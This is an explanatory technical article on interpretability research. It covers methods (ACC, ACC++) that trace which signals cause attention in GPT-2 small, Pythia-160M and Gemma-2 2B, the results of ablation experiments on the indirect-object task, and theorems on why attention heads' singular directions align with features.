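To find out whether the traced signals affect the model's answers, Franco and Crovella altered them one connection at a time. For each connection they took the earlier head's output and isolated the part that lies in the later head's signal directions. In an ablation they subtracted this part, and in a boost they added it a second time. They made each change in two ways:

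- A global change alters the earlier head's output, so every later component can receive the altered vector.
- A local change alters only the input of the one later head, and everything else in the model receives the original vector.

Ablating almost any of the tested connections reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and boosting the same connection increased it. Connections with larger contributions generally had larger effects. The increase from boosting is particularly useful evidence, because disruption alone would rarely make the right answer more likely.

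The changes were also small. A local change generally left the vector within three degrees of the original (a cosine similarity above 0.999) and typically changed its length by less than 1%. The later head therefore received a vector close to one it would normally process, unlike in the experiments that set massive activations to zero.

As a control, Franco and Crovella ablated and boosted the same number of singular directions of the later head, chosen at random from those outside the signal. They concluded that the traced connections generally have a causal effect on the task. However, the control did not match the size of the change, and an earlier head may write more along the signal directions than along the random ones. A random change of equal length would have distinguished the effect of direction from the effect of size. The tests also covered only connections in the trace, so they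 do not show how many important connections it missed.

A global change sometimes had a greater effect than a local one, presumably because several later heads read the same signal. In other cases the local change had the greater effect, perhaps because components between the two heads modify the signal after a global change.

The connections into name-mover head 9.6 were an exception. Ablating them locally reduced the head's attention scores, as expected, but improved the model's performance on the task in proportion to that reduction. Boosting them made performance worse. Ablating the same signals globally harmed performance, as usual. Compensation by later heads could explain the local result only if it more than made up for the lost attention. Franco and Crovella suspect instead that head 9.6 has a different role from the other two name-movers. Either way, the trace correctly identified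 what controls the head's attention, but this was not enough to predict the effect on the answer.

They also ablated several connections together to test the structure of the graph. Ablating two connections on parallel routes often had additive effects. For example, cutting all the outgoing connections of heads 0.9 and 0.11 globally did more damage than cutting those of either head alone. The effects often did not add up when the two connections were in series along one route, as one would expect if the second connection mostly passes on what the first supplied.

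### Competition between source tokens

The most serious problem with the 2024 method is that it explains a score in isolation, although the softmax cancels any part of the score that all source tokens share. Suppose the term of 12 in the earlier example is the same for every source token, while the term of 7 occurs only for the token the head attends to. The noise rule keeps both terms, so the trace then looks for the heads that contributed to both, although only the 7 affects where the head attends.

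Folding the biases into the matrix also includes the two bias terms that are the same for every source token. These cannot affect which source tokens the head attends to, but they contribute to the 64 terms and can change which of those 64 count as signal.

The opposite error is also possible, as in head 4.11. Along one pair of singular directions, each destination token and each source token has a single number, and the pair's contribution to the attention score is proportional to the product of the two. Suppose the fifth and sixth tokens both have positive destination numbers, and this pair alone determines attention. For the fifth token to attend to the fourth rather than to itself, the fourth must have a higher source number than the fifth. For the sixth token to attend to the fifth rather than the fourth, the fifth must have the higher source number. Both can't be true, so unless the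 destination numbers change sign from one token to the next, other directions must help determine which token receives more attention, even where a single direction supplies most of that token's score.

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) therefore decompose the difference between a token's score and the average score of its competitors. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) work with the attention weight itself and include embeddings and MLP layers among the possible senders.

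## Tracing the signals that cause attention, prompt by prompt

Attention-causal communication (ACC), which Franco and Crovella presented at NeurIPS in 2025, analyses one attention head on one prompt. When the head attends from one token to another, ACC looks for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that removing those components' outputs in that subspace would make the attention disappear.

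### Relative attention

ACC replaces the softmax with a linear measure called relative attention. This is the source token's score minus the average score of the tokens it competes with. If destination $i$ can attend to $m$ tokens, the relative attention for source $j$ is

$$r_{ij} = \text{score}_{ij} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l \neq j} \text{score}_{il}$$

Any term that adds the same amount to every token's score cancels. This removes the constant bias terms and would also remove the shared term of 12 in the earlier example.

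Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the method, state how relative attention is connected to the real attention weight. If a token's weight is above $1/m$, an equal share, its relative attention is positive. To prove this, write $a_j$ for the scaled scores and $\bar a$ for the average of all $m$ of them. Then

$$\frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_l e^{a_l}} > \frac{1}{m} \;\Rightarrow\; e^{a_j} > \frac{1}{m}\sum_l e^{a_l} \;\geq\; e^{\bar a}$$

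The last step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of several exponentials is never below the exponential of the average exponent. So $a_j$ is greater than $\bar a$, and a score above the average for all the tokens is also above the average for the others.

This implies ACC's causal guarantee, which is that if removing some contributions brings a token's relative attention to zero or below, the token's weight is at most an equal share.

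The converse is false, because a token can have positive relative attention and still get less than an equal share of the weight. With scaled scores of 3, 5, 0, 0 and 0, the first token has a relative attention of 3 − 1.25 = 1.75, but its weight is only about 0.12, below the equal share of 0.2. The second token gets most of the weight, but relative attention averages its score with three zeros and so understates its effect.

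### From a subspace to its writers

Because relative attention is linear in the scores, it splits into singular directions just as a score does:

$$r_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)\,\bigl(v_k \cdot (x_j - \bar{x})\bigr)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average vector of the competing source tokens. ACC keeps the smallest set of directions whose terms add up to at least the total. In effect, this applies the noise rule from *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) to a better quantity. ACC then divides what lies in those directions among the earlier components and keeps the smallest set of components that reaches the total.

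Suppose a token's relative attention is 8, the sum of the terms 7, 3, 1, −1 and −2. The first two terms are enough to reach 8, since they add up to 10. If four components supply 6, 3, 2 and −1 of that 10, the first two are also enough, since they supply 9. Deleting what they wrote in those two directions lowers relative attention from 8 to −1, so the head can no longer give the token more than an equal share.

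Without the restriction to singular directions, the smallest subspace would always have one dimension, because for a fixed destination token, a head's scores depend on the source tokens only through the single direction $W_{QK}^\top x_i$. That direction changes whenever the destination's vector changes, so a researcher who finds it on one prompt learns nothing about the next. The singular directions are fixed by the weights, so a researcher can check whether the same one recurs across prompts.

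Franco and Crovella applied ACC to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Besides IOI, the tasks included choosing a pronoun that matches a name and completing a span of years with a later year. The method consistently found very small subspaces. The resulting circuits performed about as well as the first published circuit for each task and model, although ACC needed only one run of the model per prompt and no comparison prompts. Altering the signals changed the models' performance but left the residual-stream vectors almost parallel to the originals.

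The method also found what Franco and Crovella call control signals, which cause attention sinks. On IOI prompts, these signals were in the source token in GPT-2 small and in the destination tokens in Gemma-2 2B. The difference fits the two architectures. In GPT-2, the source token only has to match the heads' query biases. Gemma-2 has no such biases, so each destination token has to carry something that matches the sink's key. Franco and Crovella also report a surprising amount of coordination across heads, as would be expected if many heads respond to the same control signal.

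### ACC++

ACC removes too much because relative attention differs from real attention. Suppose the five scaled scores above had been 6, 5, 0, 0 and 0, which give the first token 73% of the attention. Removing a contribution of 3 from its score would cut that to 12%. But the token's relative attention would still be 1.75, so ACC would keep adding components and directions to its explanation.

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe a revised method, ACC++, that works with the attention weight itself:

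1. Find the components that directly raise the logit of the model's answer.
2. For each attention head among them, take the pair of tokens between which it attends. Split the output of every earlier component into one candidate signal per singular direction of that head.
3. Tabulate how much each candidate adds to the score of every source token. Together the candidates add up exactly to the head's scores.
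4. Calculate how much credit each candidate deserves for the weight on the chosen token.
5. Remove the candidates in order of credit, recalculating the weight each time, until it falls below $2.5/m$. The removed candidates are the signals.
6. Add a connection from each component that wrote a signal. If that component is itself a head, repeat from step 2.

The search runs separately for the destination and source tokens. Removing a destination candidate deletes one component's contribution along $u_k$ at the destination token. Removing a source candidate deletes the component's contribution along $v_k$ at every source token, because the attention weight also depends on the competing tokens. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, 118 earlier outputs and 64 directions give 7,552 candidates on each side.

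Step 4 uses integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a model's output among its inputs. It multiplies all the scores by a number $t$ that rises from 0 to 1, so that attention starts out evenly spread and ends at its real values. At each point it calculates how quickly the weight on token $j$ would grow if the candidate's contribution grew, and it adds up the results. If candidate $c$ adds $C_{cl}$ to the scaled score of source token $l$, and $p_l(t)$ is that token's weight at point $t$, the credit is

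$$\text{IG}_c = \int_0^1 p_j(t)\left(C_{cj} - \sum_l p_l(t)\,C_{cl}\right)dt$$

The bracket compares what the candidate adds to token $j$ with the average of what it adds to all the tokens, weighted by their current attention. A candidate that adds the same amount to every token gets no credit. All the candidates' credits add up to the real weight minus $1/m$.

In the earlier example, the tokens' scores are 6, 5, 0, 0 and 0. One candidate adds 2 to the first token's score, while another adds 2 to both the first and the second. Relative attention assigns these candidates 2 and 1.5, so they look almost equally important. Integrated gradients assigns them about 0.45 and 0.12, because also raising the score of the second token, the only other one with a high score, offsets most of the increase in attention to the first.

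The removal procedure is greedy, so it does not guarantee the smallest possible set. Franco and colleagues calculate the credits once, at the start. They tried recalculating them after each removal, but this produced worse circuits.

Franco and colleagues chose the threshold from the distribution of attention weights. When they multiplied each weight by the number of available tokens, most values were small, and the distribution had a long tail that began at about 2.5 in all three models. With 20 tokens, this puts the threshold at an attention weight of 12.5%. A head that divides its attention equally between two names gives each well over 12.5%, so ACC++ can trace it, whereas the 2024 trace skipped such heads. They say it is unclear how well this threshold would work in other settings.

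Tracing a prompt takes 5 to 10 seconds on ordinary processors for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and about a minute on a data-centre GPU for Gemma-2 2B.

### Biases and rotary position encoding

ACC appended a 1 to every vector to handle biases, and used a separate QK matrix for every distance between tokens to handle rotary position encoding. ACC++ needs only one matrix and one singular value decomposition per attention head.

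To handle biases, it finds a residual-stream vector that the query weights turn into the query bias, and adds this vector to every destination token. It does the same for source tokens with the key weights and key bias. In the earlier one-number example, the query weight was 2 and the query bias 1, so it adds 0.5 to the destination token. The key weight was 3 and the key bias −1, so it adds −1/3 to the source token. A destination token of 2 and a source token of 1 then give (2.5 × 2) × (2/3 × 3) = 10, the same score as before.

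ACC++ handles rotary encoding similarly. It converts the destination's vector to a query, rotates it by the angle for its position and converts it back into a residual-stream vector. Multiplying the rotated vectors by the fixed QK matrix gives the correct score. Both methods require undoing the query and key weights on their output, which has as many dimensions as the head is wide (64, for example). Franco and colleagues checked that this is numerically safe in the three models.

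With the single matrix, how the score splits into singular directions depends on where the two tokens are in the text, even though their positions affect the score only through the distance between them. If the same words appeared ten places later, a head could give the same score through different directions. A recurring singular direction is therefore harder to interpret in Pythia and Gemma than in GPT-2, which does not use rotary encoding.

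### How small the circuits are

Franco and colleagues repeated the ACC experiments with the new method. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, the average graph shrank from 7,086 connections to 215. Across the tasks and models, the circuits performed about as well as before. Most signals now used only one singular direction.

Better attribution may explain only part of the reduction. ACC removes contributions until the weight is guaranteed to be no more than an equal share, while ACC++ stops as soon as the weight is less than 2.5 times an equal share. One-dimensional signals are also common partly because the method treats each direction as a separate candidate and stops removing directions as early as it can.

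To study IOI more closely, the researchers built 3,000 prompts from 15 sentence patterns and two name orders, ABBA and BABA, where A is the right answer and B is the repeated name. "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is an ABBA prompt, with the answer, "Mary", as the final A. If "John and Mary" comes first instead, the prompt is BABA. The researchers traced every prompt that a model answered correctly.

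| Model | Average nodes | ABBA | BABA | Average connections, counted per singular direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92 | 85 | 99 | 224 |
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 74 | 85 | 203 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 94 | 86 | 102 | 375 |

The traces use a tiny fraction of the possible connections in GPT-2 small, which has 10,296 from a component to a later head, and 64 times as many if each direction is counted separately. The traces are still larger than the 26-head circuit found by path patching, partly because they include MLP layers and follow signals back to the embeddings. The two approaches agree on the centre of the circuit. In the GPT-2 small traces, the heads with the most incoming connections were 9.9 (a name-mover), 8.6 (an inhibition head) and 9.6 (a name-mover).

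### Describing the signals

A trace contains hundreds of signals, too many to interpret by hand, so Franco and colleagues automated the work by adapting a procedure that other researchers had developed for sparse autoencoders. For each signal, they searched ordinary text for the token pairs on which it was strongest. One language model proposed a short description of what the pairs had in common. A second model then read 20 of the strongest examples mixed with 20 random ones and judged which fitted the description.

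A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often on the strongest examples than on random ones, after correcting for the many signals tested.

| | Median accuracy of the judge | Signals judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 70% | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 65% | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 60% | 31% |
| Sparse autoencoder features, from earlier work | 76% | not reported |

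Guessing would give 50%. The autoencoder figure comes from a separate study, so the comparison is rough. It makes sense that autoencoder features score higher, since their training is meant to separate overlapping features. ACC++ selects signals for their effect on attention, regardless of how easy they are to describe.

The descriptions of signals in the larger model, Gemma-2 2B, were often too broad. Its median precision and recall imply that the judge typically accepted about 16 of the 20 strongest examples but also about 12 of the 20 random ones, compared with about 17 and 8 for GPT-2 small. The language model that wrote the descriptions was also overconfident. It was told to offer one only if it was more than 90% certain, yet it declined for fewer than 1% of signals in every model.

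The search for strong examples favours signals that directly raise a token pair's score, so it may miss the purpose of a signal that works by lowering a competitor's score. Franco and colleagues expect this bias to skew the descriptions towards simple features of words and grammar.

### Different prompts, different circuits

To compare circuits, the researchers listed each circuit's connections and the singular direction each connection used. They measured the distance between two lists as one minus the fraction of all distinct items that appeared in both lists. For example, two circuits with 200 items each, 100 of them shared, have a distance of 0.67 between them. The researchers then grouped the circuits with a clustering algorithm.

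GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clear groups by name order, ABBA and BABA. Pythia-160M's circuits grouped mainly by wording, with little sign of a split by name order. Gemma-2 2B's circuits separated only weakly by name order, and those from the same sentence pattern were barely more alike than circuits in general. Franco and colleagues conclude that none of the three models has a single IOI circuit.

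The groups of circuits were less distinct when the researchers compared only components, or only connections without their directions, so much of the variation is in the directions through which components communicate. In Pythia, the position effect described above could produce some of this variation, because a change of wording usually moves the names to new positions while a change of name order does not. The effect cannot explain everything, because Gemma also uses rotary encoding but does not group by wording, and the size of Pythia's circuits varies too. Patterns that open with a clause such as "While John and Mary were working at the store" needed 91 to 108 nodes on average, compared with 61 to 79 for the others.

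Franco and colleagues represented each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the rest. In GPT-2 small, head 5.9 received nearly the same signals in the representative ABBA and BABA circuits. Some other functions were performed by different heads in the two circuits. For example, the destination signals of head 3.2 in the BABA circuit closely matched those of head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit. Name-mover head 9.9 appeared in both circuits but received different signals in each.

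The descriptions suggest why. The BABA prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as the second item in a parallel pair, and inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to". Head 9.9 attends from "to" to "Kelly" because these signals match. In ordinary text, the signal from head 8.6 is strongest on pairs such as x and y in code, or the proteins IRS-1 and IRS-2.

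In the ABBA prompt, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the correct name, "Justin", comes first, so a marker for second items would pick out "Daniel". Heads 0.9, 0.11 and 1.9 instead mark "Justin" with more general signals about structure and position. Head 8.6 again writes the match at "to", which is described here as a token that repeats or mirrors an earlier element.

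These two mechanisms may be less distinct than their descriptions imply. Merullo and colleagues found that a single direction can steer head 9.9 away from either name, depending on the value along it. A position signal of that kind would point in opposite directions in ABBA and BABA prompts, and the destination signals reaching head 9.9 do have a negative cosine similarity. But a simple reversal would also make the source signals opposite, and their similarity is close to zero. The way the model marks the names therefore seems to differ between the two prompt types by more than a change of sign.

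The traces also include computation that the 2024 method could not detect because it ignored MLP layers. In the ABBA circuit, five MLP layers and head 0.8 mark "Justin" as a proper noun. A matching signal at "to" makes heads 9.9 and 10.0 attend more to the name.

In Pythia, the traces can link a difference between circuits to a particular word. Two of the sentence patterns differ only in whether people were "working at" or "commuting to" a place. Their representative circuits were very similar, but with "commuting to", head 4.5 also acted at the final "to". This pattern contains "to" twice, and the signal that head 4.5 receives marks the second one as coming before a noun phrase, which may help the model distinguish it from the first.

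### IOI in four languages

The researchers also wrote 800 IOI prompts, 200 each in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using equivalent sentences. They traced these prompts in Gemma-2 2B and in mGPT, a multilingual model. In both models, mostly the same heads and MLP layers took part in every language. When the comparison included singular directions, the circuits grouped by language. In mGPT they also grouped by name order.

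Franco and colleagues interpret this as shared components carrying language-specific signals. The evidence that the components are shared is stronger than the evidence that the signals are language-specific. Circuits for French prompts could resemble each other simply because the prompts contain the same French words in the same places.

They then compared the average distance between two languages' circuits in Gemma-2 2B with linguists' measures of how much the languages differ. Circuit distance correlated strongly with differences in syntax and with how distantly the languages are related, but not significantly with four other measures, including differences in sound and geography. The four languages give only six pairs, and three of those include English, the only non-Romance language, so the correlations may show little more than that English differs from the other three.

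### From attention to the answer

ACC++ guarantees an effect only on one head's attention. It keeps selecting signals until removing them brings the attention weight below the threshold, with everything else held fixed, including the other token's vector and the normalisation. This does not establish whether the model's answer depends on that attention. In the 2024 experiments, cutting the signals to head 9.6 reduced its attention as predicted but improved the model's performance on the task.

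Ablating and boosting the traced signals during IOI substantially altered performance in all three models, while changing randomly chosen signals had a much weaker effect. The interventions barely changed the direction or length of the residual-stream vectors, so the results are unlikely to come from pushing the model into an abnormal state. These results show that the traced signals matter to the answer in IOI, but not that each connection in a graph does or that the verbal description of a signal is right.

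The graphs also omit some causes, because every connection ends at a head's attention. A trace can show why a head attended to a token, but not where the information it copied came from. MLP layers can send signals, but no connection leads into them, so a trace stops when it reaches one.

In a factual recall example, Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Starting from the logit for "Austin", ACC++ traced the attention back to several signals, including two from the embedding of "Dallas". One acts when "Dallas" is the destination token and is described as representing major cities beginning with D. The other acts when "Dallas" is the source token and is described as representing references to Dallas, Texas, and things associated with it. Different singular directions thus pick out different parts of the same embedding vector. Another signal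 represents the relation in phrases of the form "X containing Y". Others have vaguer descriptions, such as links between dates and places or predictable endings to stock phrases.

We would expect these signals if the model first identified Texas and then recalled its capital. But they only explain why heads attend where they do, and the step from Texas to Austin could happen in an MLP layer or in the information a head copies. A more direct test of the two-step account would be to replace the signals for "Dallas" with those for "Oakland" and check whether the answer changes to "Sacramento".

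A translation example quantifies the difference. The prompt is an English sentence in which Mary gives someone "a book and a card", followed by its French translation, which breaks off after "un livre et une". Gemma-2 2B continues with "carte", the French for "card", with a probability of 99%. Without the English sentence, the probability is about 8%. The traced components contribute 21.9 to the logit for "carte". Two heads that attend from "une" to the English word "card" contribute 4.1 of this, and four MLP layers contribute 14.8.

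The MLP layers make the largest contributions to the logit for the answer, "carte". The largest of these, from layer 24, adds 6.2 to that logit but 8.4 to the logit for the runner-up, "lettre", so its direct contribution favours the wrong word. The two heads that attend to "card" appear only in the trace for "carte". ACC++ can identify the signals that direct these heads to "card", but it can't trace how much of the copied information the later MLP layers use.

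## Why singular directions should match features

Singular value decomposition produces perpendicular directions from any matrix, even one filled with random numbers, so those directions need not correspond to anything a model represents. Merullo and colleagues, and later Franco and Crovella, nevertheless treated the singular directions of attention heads as candidate features. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco and colleagues ask why a singular direction should match any feature at all. Matches with several features also need explaining, because features that match different singular directions on the same side of a head must be nearly perpendicular to one another, whereas superposition makes features overlap.

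### A toy model with an attention head

Nobody can list the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues started with a small network whose features they could observe. It extends the autoencoder that Elhage, Hume and colleagues had used to study superposition. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Here, each input is a list of feature strengths. Each feature is present with a fixed probability, and its strength is then a random number between 0 and 1. The network learns a direction $w_k$ for every feature and builds a token's vector by adding them up:

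$$x = \sum_k f_k\, w_k$$

where $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$. To recover a strength, the network takes the dot product of $x$ with $w_k$, adds a learned bias and replaces negative results with zero. There are more features than dimensions, so superposition makes the reconstruction imperfect.

The researchers then added an attention head that compares a destination token with several source tokens. They chose which pairs of features should attract attention, and set the target score for destination $i$ and source $j$ to

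$$\text{target}_{ij} = \sum_{k,l} T_{kl}\, f_k^{(i)} f_l^{(j)}$$

Suppose $T$ is 10 for one pair of features and zero for all others. If the destination has the first feature at strength 0.8 and the source has the second at 0.5, the target score is 4. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's weights together to reduce both the reconstruction error and the mismatch between the head's attention weights and those the target scores would produce.

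### What the training produced

Without the attention head, the network represented 20 features in 10 dimensions as ten pairs of opposite directions, one pair per dimension. Franco and colleagues then trained the network with a head that should attend when one chosen feature was in the destination and another was in the source. The QK matrix had one large singular value. The corresponding destination-side direction lined up with the first feature, and the source-side direction with the second. Both features also became perpendicular to all the others, which left the remaining 18 to share eight dimensions.

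A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 chosen pairs, with target values falling from 26 for the first pair to 7 for the last. All 40 chosen features lined up with singular directions, and the singular values followed the order of the targets. If the 40 features are also perpendicular to one another, the other 60 must share the remaining ten dimensions. The features the head uses would then have their own axes because the features it doesn't use are crowded together. In a real model, many heads read the same residual stream, and a feature that one head doesn't use may be essential to another, so this solution may not be possible.

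The researchers tracked alignment during a run with four pairs and 10,000 training steps. The pairs aligned one at a time, starting with the one that had the highest target. Within each pair, the singular direction tended to move first, and the feature then moved toward it. Alignment in this model therefore arises partly because the representation adapts to the head.

The result held for 10 to 30 features, for head widths from 10 down to 4, and when the relative weight of the two errors varied over two orders of magnitude. It failed when features were rare. At a frequency of 3.8%, near the lowest at which the result held, both features of a pair coincide in about one comparison in 700. At 2%, they coincide in one in 2,500, too rarely for the network to learn them. Common features also aligned earlier in training, so rare ones might only need more examples.

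### Theorem 1

The singular directions of $W_{QK}$ plausibly align with features. Suppose a head should attend when feature $a$ is in the destination and feature $b$ is in the source. Then $a^\top W_{QK}\,b$ has to be high, while other features in the destination should score low with $b$. This pulls $W_{QK}\,b$ towards $a$, and the same reasoning pulls $W_{QK}^\top a$ towards $b$. Applying $W_{QK}$ and then $W_{QK}^\top$ therefore brings $b$ back to roughly its own direction, which makes $b$ approximately a singular direction.

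Theorem 1 gives an exact result for fixed features and one chosen pair. It uses the features' Gram matrix, which records how heavily the features together cover each direction. For destination tokens, the Gram matrix is $G = \sum_k w_k w_k^\top$. Source tokens may have a different set of features, with a Gram matrix $H$. The QK matrix that minimises the attention error is then

$$W_{QK} = \alpha\,(G^{-1}a)\,(H^{-1}b)^\top$$

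where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. This matrix has rank one, and its singular directions are $G^{-1}a$ and $H^{-1}b$, rescaled to length one.

The inverse corrects for overlap. Take three features in two dimensions: $a = (1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.64 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad G^{-1}a = (0.82,\ -0.24)$$

A head that read along $a$ would respond with 1 to the first feature, 0 to the second and 0.6 to the third, so it would often mistake the third for the first. Reading along $G^{-1}a$, which is 16 degrees from $a$, gives 0.82, −0.24 and 0.30. The response to the third feature drops from 60% to 37% of the response to the first, while the response to the second becomes slightly negative.

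The proof relies on the fact that softmax turns two sets of scores into the same weights only if the scores differ by a constant. The attention error is lowest only if the head's attention weights match the target's on every input, so the head must reproduce the target's score difference between every pair of source tokens. Because tokens are random sums of features that span the whole space, only one matrix gives the right differences for all of them.

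The theorem assumes more than the toy experiment did. Its target scores come from a rank-one matrix applied to the tokens, so a rank-one solution exists by assumption, and the theorem shows that training on these targets has no other solution. In the experiment, the targets came from the true feature strengths, which a head usually cannot recover exactly from overlapping features. The formula gives the least-squares approximation, with responses to individual feature pairs as close as possible to 1 for the chosen pair and 0 for all others. The toy runs are the evidence that a head trained on the true strengths learns nearly the same solution.

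### Evenly and unevenly spread features

If the features are spread equally in all directions, the Gram matrix $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Its inverse then changes only the length of $a$, so the singular direction matches the feature exactly. Ten pairs of opposite unit vectors in ten dimensions meet this condition, since $G$ is twice the identity. Five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions also meet it, even though they overlap.

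Theorem 2 covers features that are almost evenly spread. For $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, the Gram matrix is $G = \frac{N}{D}(I + E)$, where the size of $E$ is the largest relative departure from even coverage. If this size is 0.05 for both the destination and the source features, each singular direction is within about 15 degrees of its feature. At 0.1 the limit is 52 degrees, and above roughly 0.11 the theorem gives no guarantee. The bound is conservative. For the three features in the example above, the size of $E$ is 0.33, but the singular direction is only 16 degrees off.

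Real features appear to be far more uneven. Franco and colleagues measured sparse autoencoder dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 24,576 directions per layer, and found values from 10 to 55. The most crowded direction in a layer therefore had 11 to 56 times the share it would have under an even spread. The theorem gives no guarantee for such a model.

They tested this range in the toy model by fixing 20 features in 10 dimensions, stretching all of them along a random direction, and training only the head on four pairs. The mean cosine similarity between a feature and its closest singular direction stayed above 0.75 (an angle of about 41 degrees). A random vector would already average about 0.6 with the closest of ten singular directions, so at the low end the alignment was only moderately better than chance.

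Theorem 1 suggests correcting the singular direction by multiplying it by the Gram matrix, which cancels the inverse and recovers the feature. In the example, $G\,(0.82, -0.24) = (1, 0)$. In a language model, this correction requires knowing how all the features are spread, which a sparse dictionary can only estimate.

### How a head's features become perpendicular

Another theorem addresses the spacing between features. It assumes that one pair, $a_1$ and $b_1$, already lies along the strongest singular directions, holds the QK matrix fixed and lets a second pair, $a_2$ and $b_2$, move. The quantity to minimise is the attention error plus a penalty for overlap on the source side:

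$$\text{attention error} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(b_1 \cdot b_2)^2$$

If the attention error can reach its minimum with $b_2$ perpendicular to $b_1$, then they are perpendicular in every optimal arrangement, because overlap would add a penalty without reducing the error further.

The penalty stands in for the toy model's reconstruction error. It applies to only two features, which can always be perpendicular, whereas 20 features in 10 dimensions cannot all be. The theorem therefore does not explain which features overlap. The likely explanation is that overlap between two features the head ignores harms only reconstruction, while overlap with one of the head's features also misdirects attention.

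### The test in Pythia-160M

Without a list of true features, researchers cannot check alignment directly in a language model, but they can test one of its consequences. If a token pair contains only a few features that a head responds to, and each lies along a singular direction, then a few of the 64 terms should supply most of the relative attention, the token's lead over its competitors' average score. To measure this, Franco and colleagues borrowed a formula from research on neurons in the primate visual cortex. For terms $t_1, \dots, t_n$,

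$$S = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k |t_k|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k t_k^2}$$

The value is 1 if all terms have the same magnitude and $1/n$ if only one is nonzero. If two of 64 terms are equal and the rest are zero, the value is 2/64, or about 0.03. Random terms from a normal distribution centred on zero would give about 0.64.

In the toy model, $S$ fell during training for token pairs that contained one of the chosen feature pairs. It was higher when two were present and much higher when none were. The size of each term also followed the strength of the matching feature pair. GPT-2 small fits this pattern less well, because a few directions also dominated the scores of heads that were *not* attending. Real heads may have features that suppress attention to a token, which the toy head lacked.

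The theorems do not cover rotary position encoding, which Pythia uses, but a preliminary toy run suggests that features can still align with singular directions when it is used. Features whose effect did not depend on position aligned with the singular directions of the unrotated QK matrix, and were represented in the parts of the head that rotate most slowly. A pair of features whose target varied with distance also aligned, and was represented in the part that rotates at the matching rate.

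Franco and colleagues then followed Pythia-160M through training, using checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps. On one IOI prompt, they examined 12 heads that earlier work had assigned to the model's IOI circuit, including four name-movers and three inhibition heads. The average value of $S$ fell during training, and its curve had a similar shape to the toy model's with one feature pair present. The heads typically needed only one to four singular directions to reach the full relative attention, and this number also fell. Some heads remained less sparse, perhaps because they respond to more features. The training curves come from a single prompt, so they give little indication of how much the result varies.

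### Why low rank is not the explanation

In Pythia, the largest terms often came from among the smallest singular values. A direction with a singular value of 0.5 can outweigh one with a singular value of 10 only if the product of the two tokens' components along it is more than 20 times as large. The sparsity must therefore depend on how the token vectors line up with the directions, as in GPT-2 small. If it arose only because these QK matrices have few sizeable singular values, the same few terms would tend to dominate whatever the tokens contained.

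The rotation control supports the same conclusion. Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular directions while keeping the singular values, and therefore the rank, unchanged. With the rotated directions, $S$ no longer declined over training.

The prominence of small singular values does not match the toy runs, where the most important pair had the largest singular value. The toy features all had strengths on the same scale, but an earlier layer in Pythia might write a feature so strongly that a later head can detect it with little weight. An uneven spread of features could have a similar effect. If $a$ lies in a crowded direction, $G^{-1}a$ is short, and the pair has a small singular value by Theorem 1.

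Singular values are a poor guide to importance in other models too. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, ranked each head's pairs of singular directions in two ways: by singular value alone, and by singular value multiplied by how much tokens vary along the two directions. Variation matters because the softmax cancels whatever a pair adds equally to every source token's score. They removed the lowest-ranked pairs from four middle layers of RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, and tested it on answering questions about news articles. Its score for overlap with the correct answers, out of 100, was 70.8 before the change. It fell to 20.7 under the first ranking but only to 59.8 under the second, although the first kept about ten more pairs per head.

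### Sparsity without alignment

Alignment predicts sparsity, but sparsity can also occur without alignment. Suppose a head responds equally strongly to two pairs of features, all of length one, with $a_1$ perpendicular to $a_2$ and $b_1$ perpendicular to $b_2$. Its QK matrix can be written in two ways:

$$a_1 b_1^\top + a_2 b_2^\top = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_1+a_2)(b_1+b_2)^\top + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_1-a_2)(b_1-b_2)^\top$$

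Both are valid singular value decompositions. In the second, every singular direction is 45 degrees from the features it mixes. A token pair containing only $a_1$ and $b_1$ produces two equal terms, so $S$ is still only about 0.03. The same mixing can occur when the singular values are nearly equal, which is the instability a commenter raised with Millidge and Black. The toy runs with several pairs avoided this mixing because each pair had a different target.

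The result from Sanyal and colleagues suggests another possible cause of the sparsity. If the tokens in a layer vary mostly along a few directions, and some of a head's singular directions lie close to these, a few terms will dominate the attention score whether or not the directions correspond to single features. The rotation control cannot rule this out, because random directions would each capture little of that variation. The control also changes the head's QK matrix. A stricter control would keep the matrix and split the same scores along other axes of the head's 64-dimensional internal space.

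There is some evidence that variation is not the whole explanation. If it were, a head should rely on much the same directions for every prompt, but ACC++ found that the directions used in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit changed with the order of the names. Franco and colleagues did not test the match directly, which would mean taking features identified by another method and measuring their angles to the singular directions. They cite studies in which singular directions were readable and affected a model's behaviour, but both could also be true of a direction halfway between two related features.

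### Crowded heads and shared features

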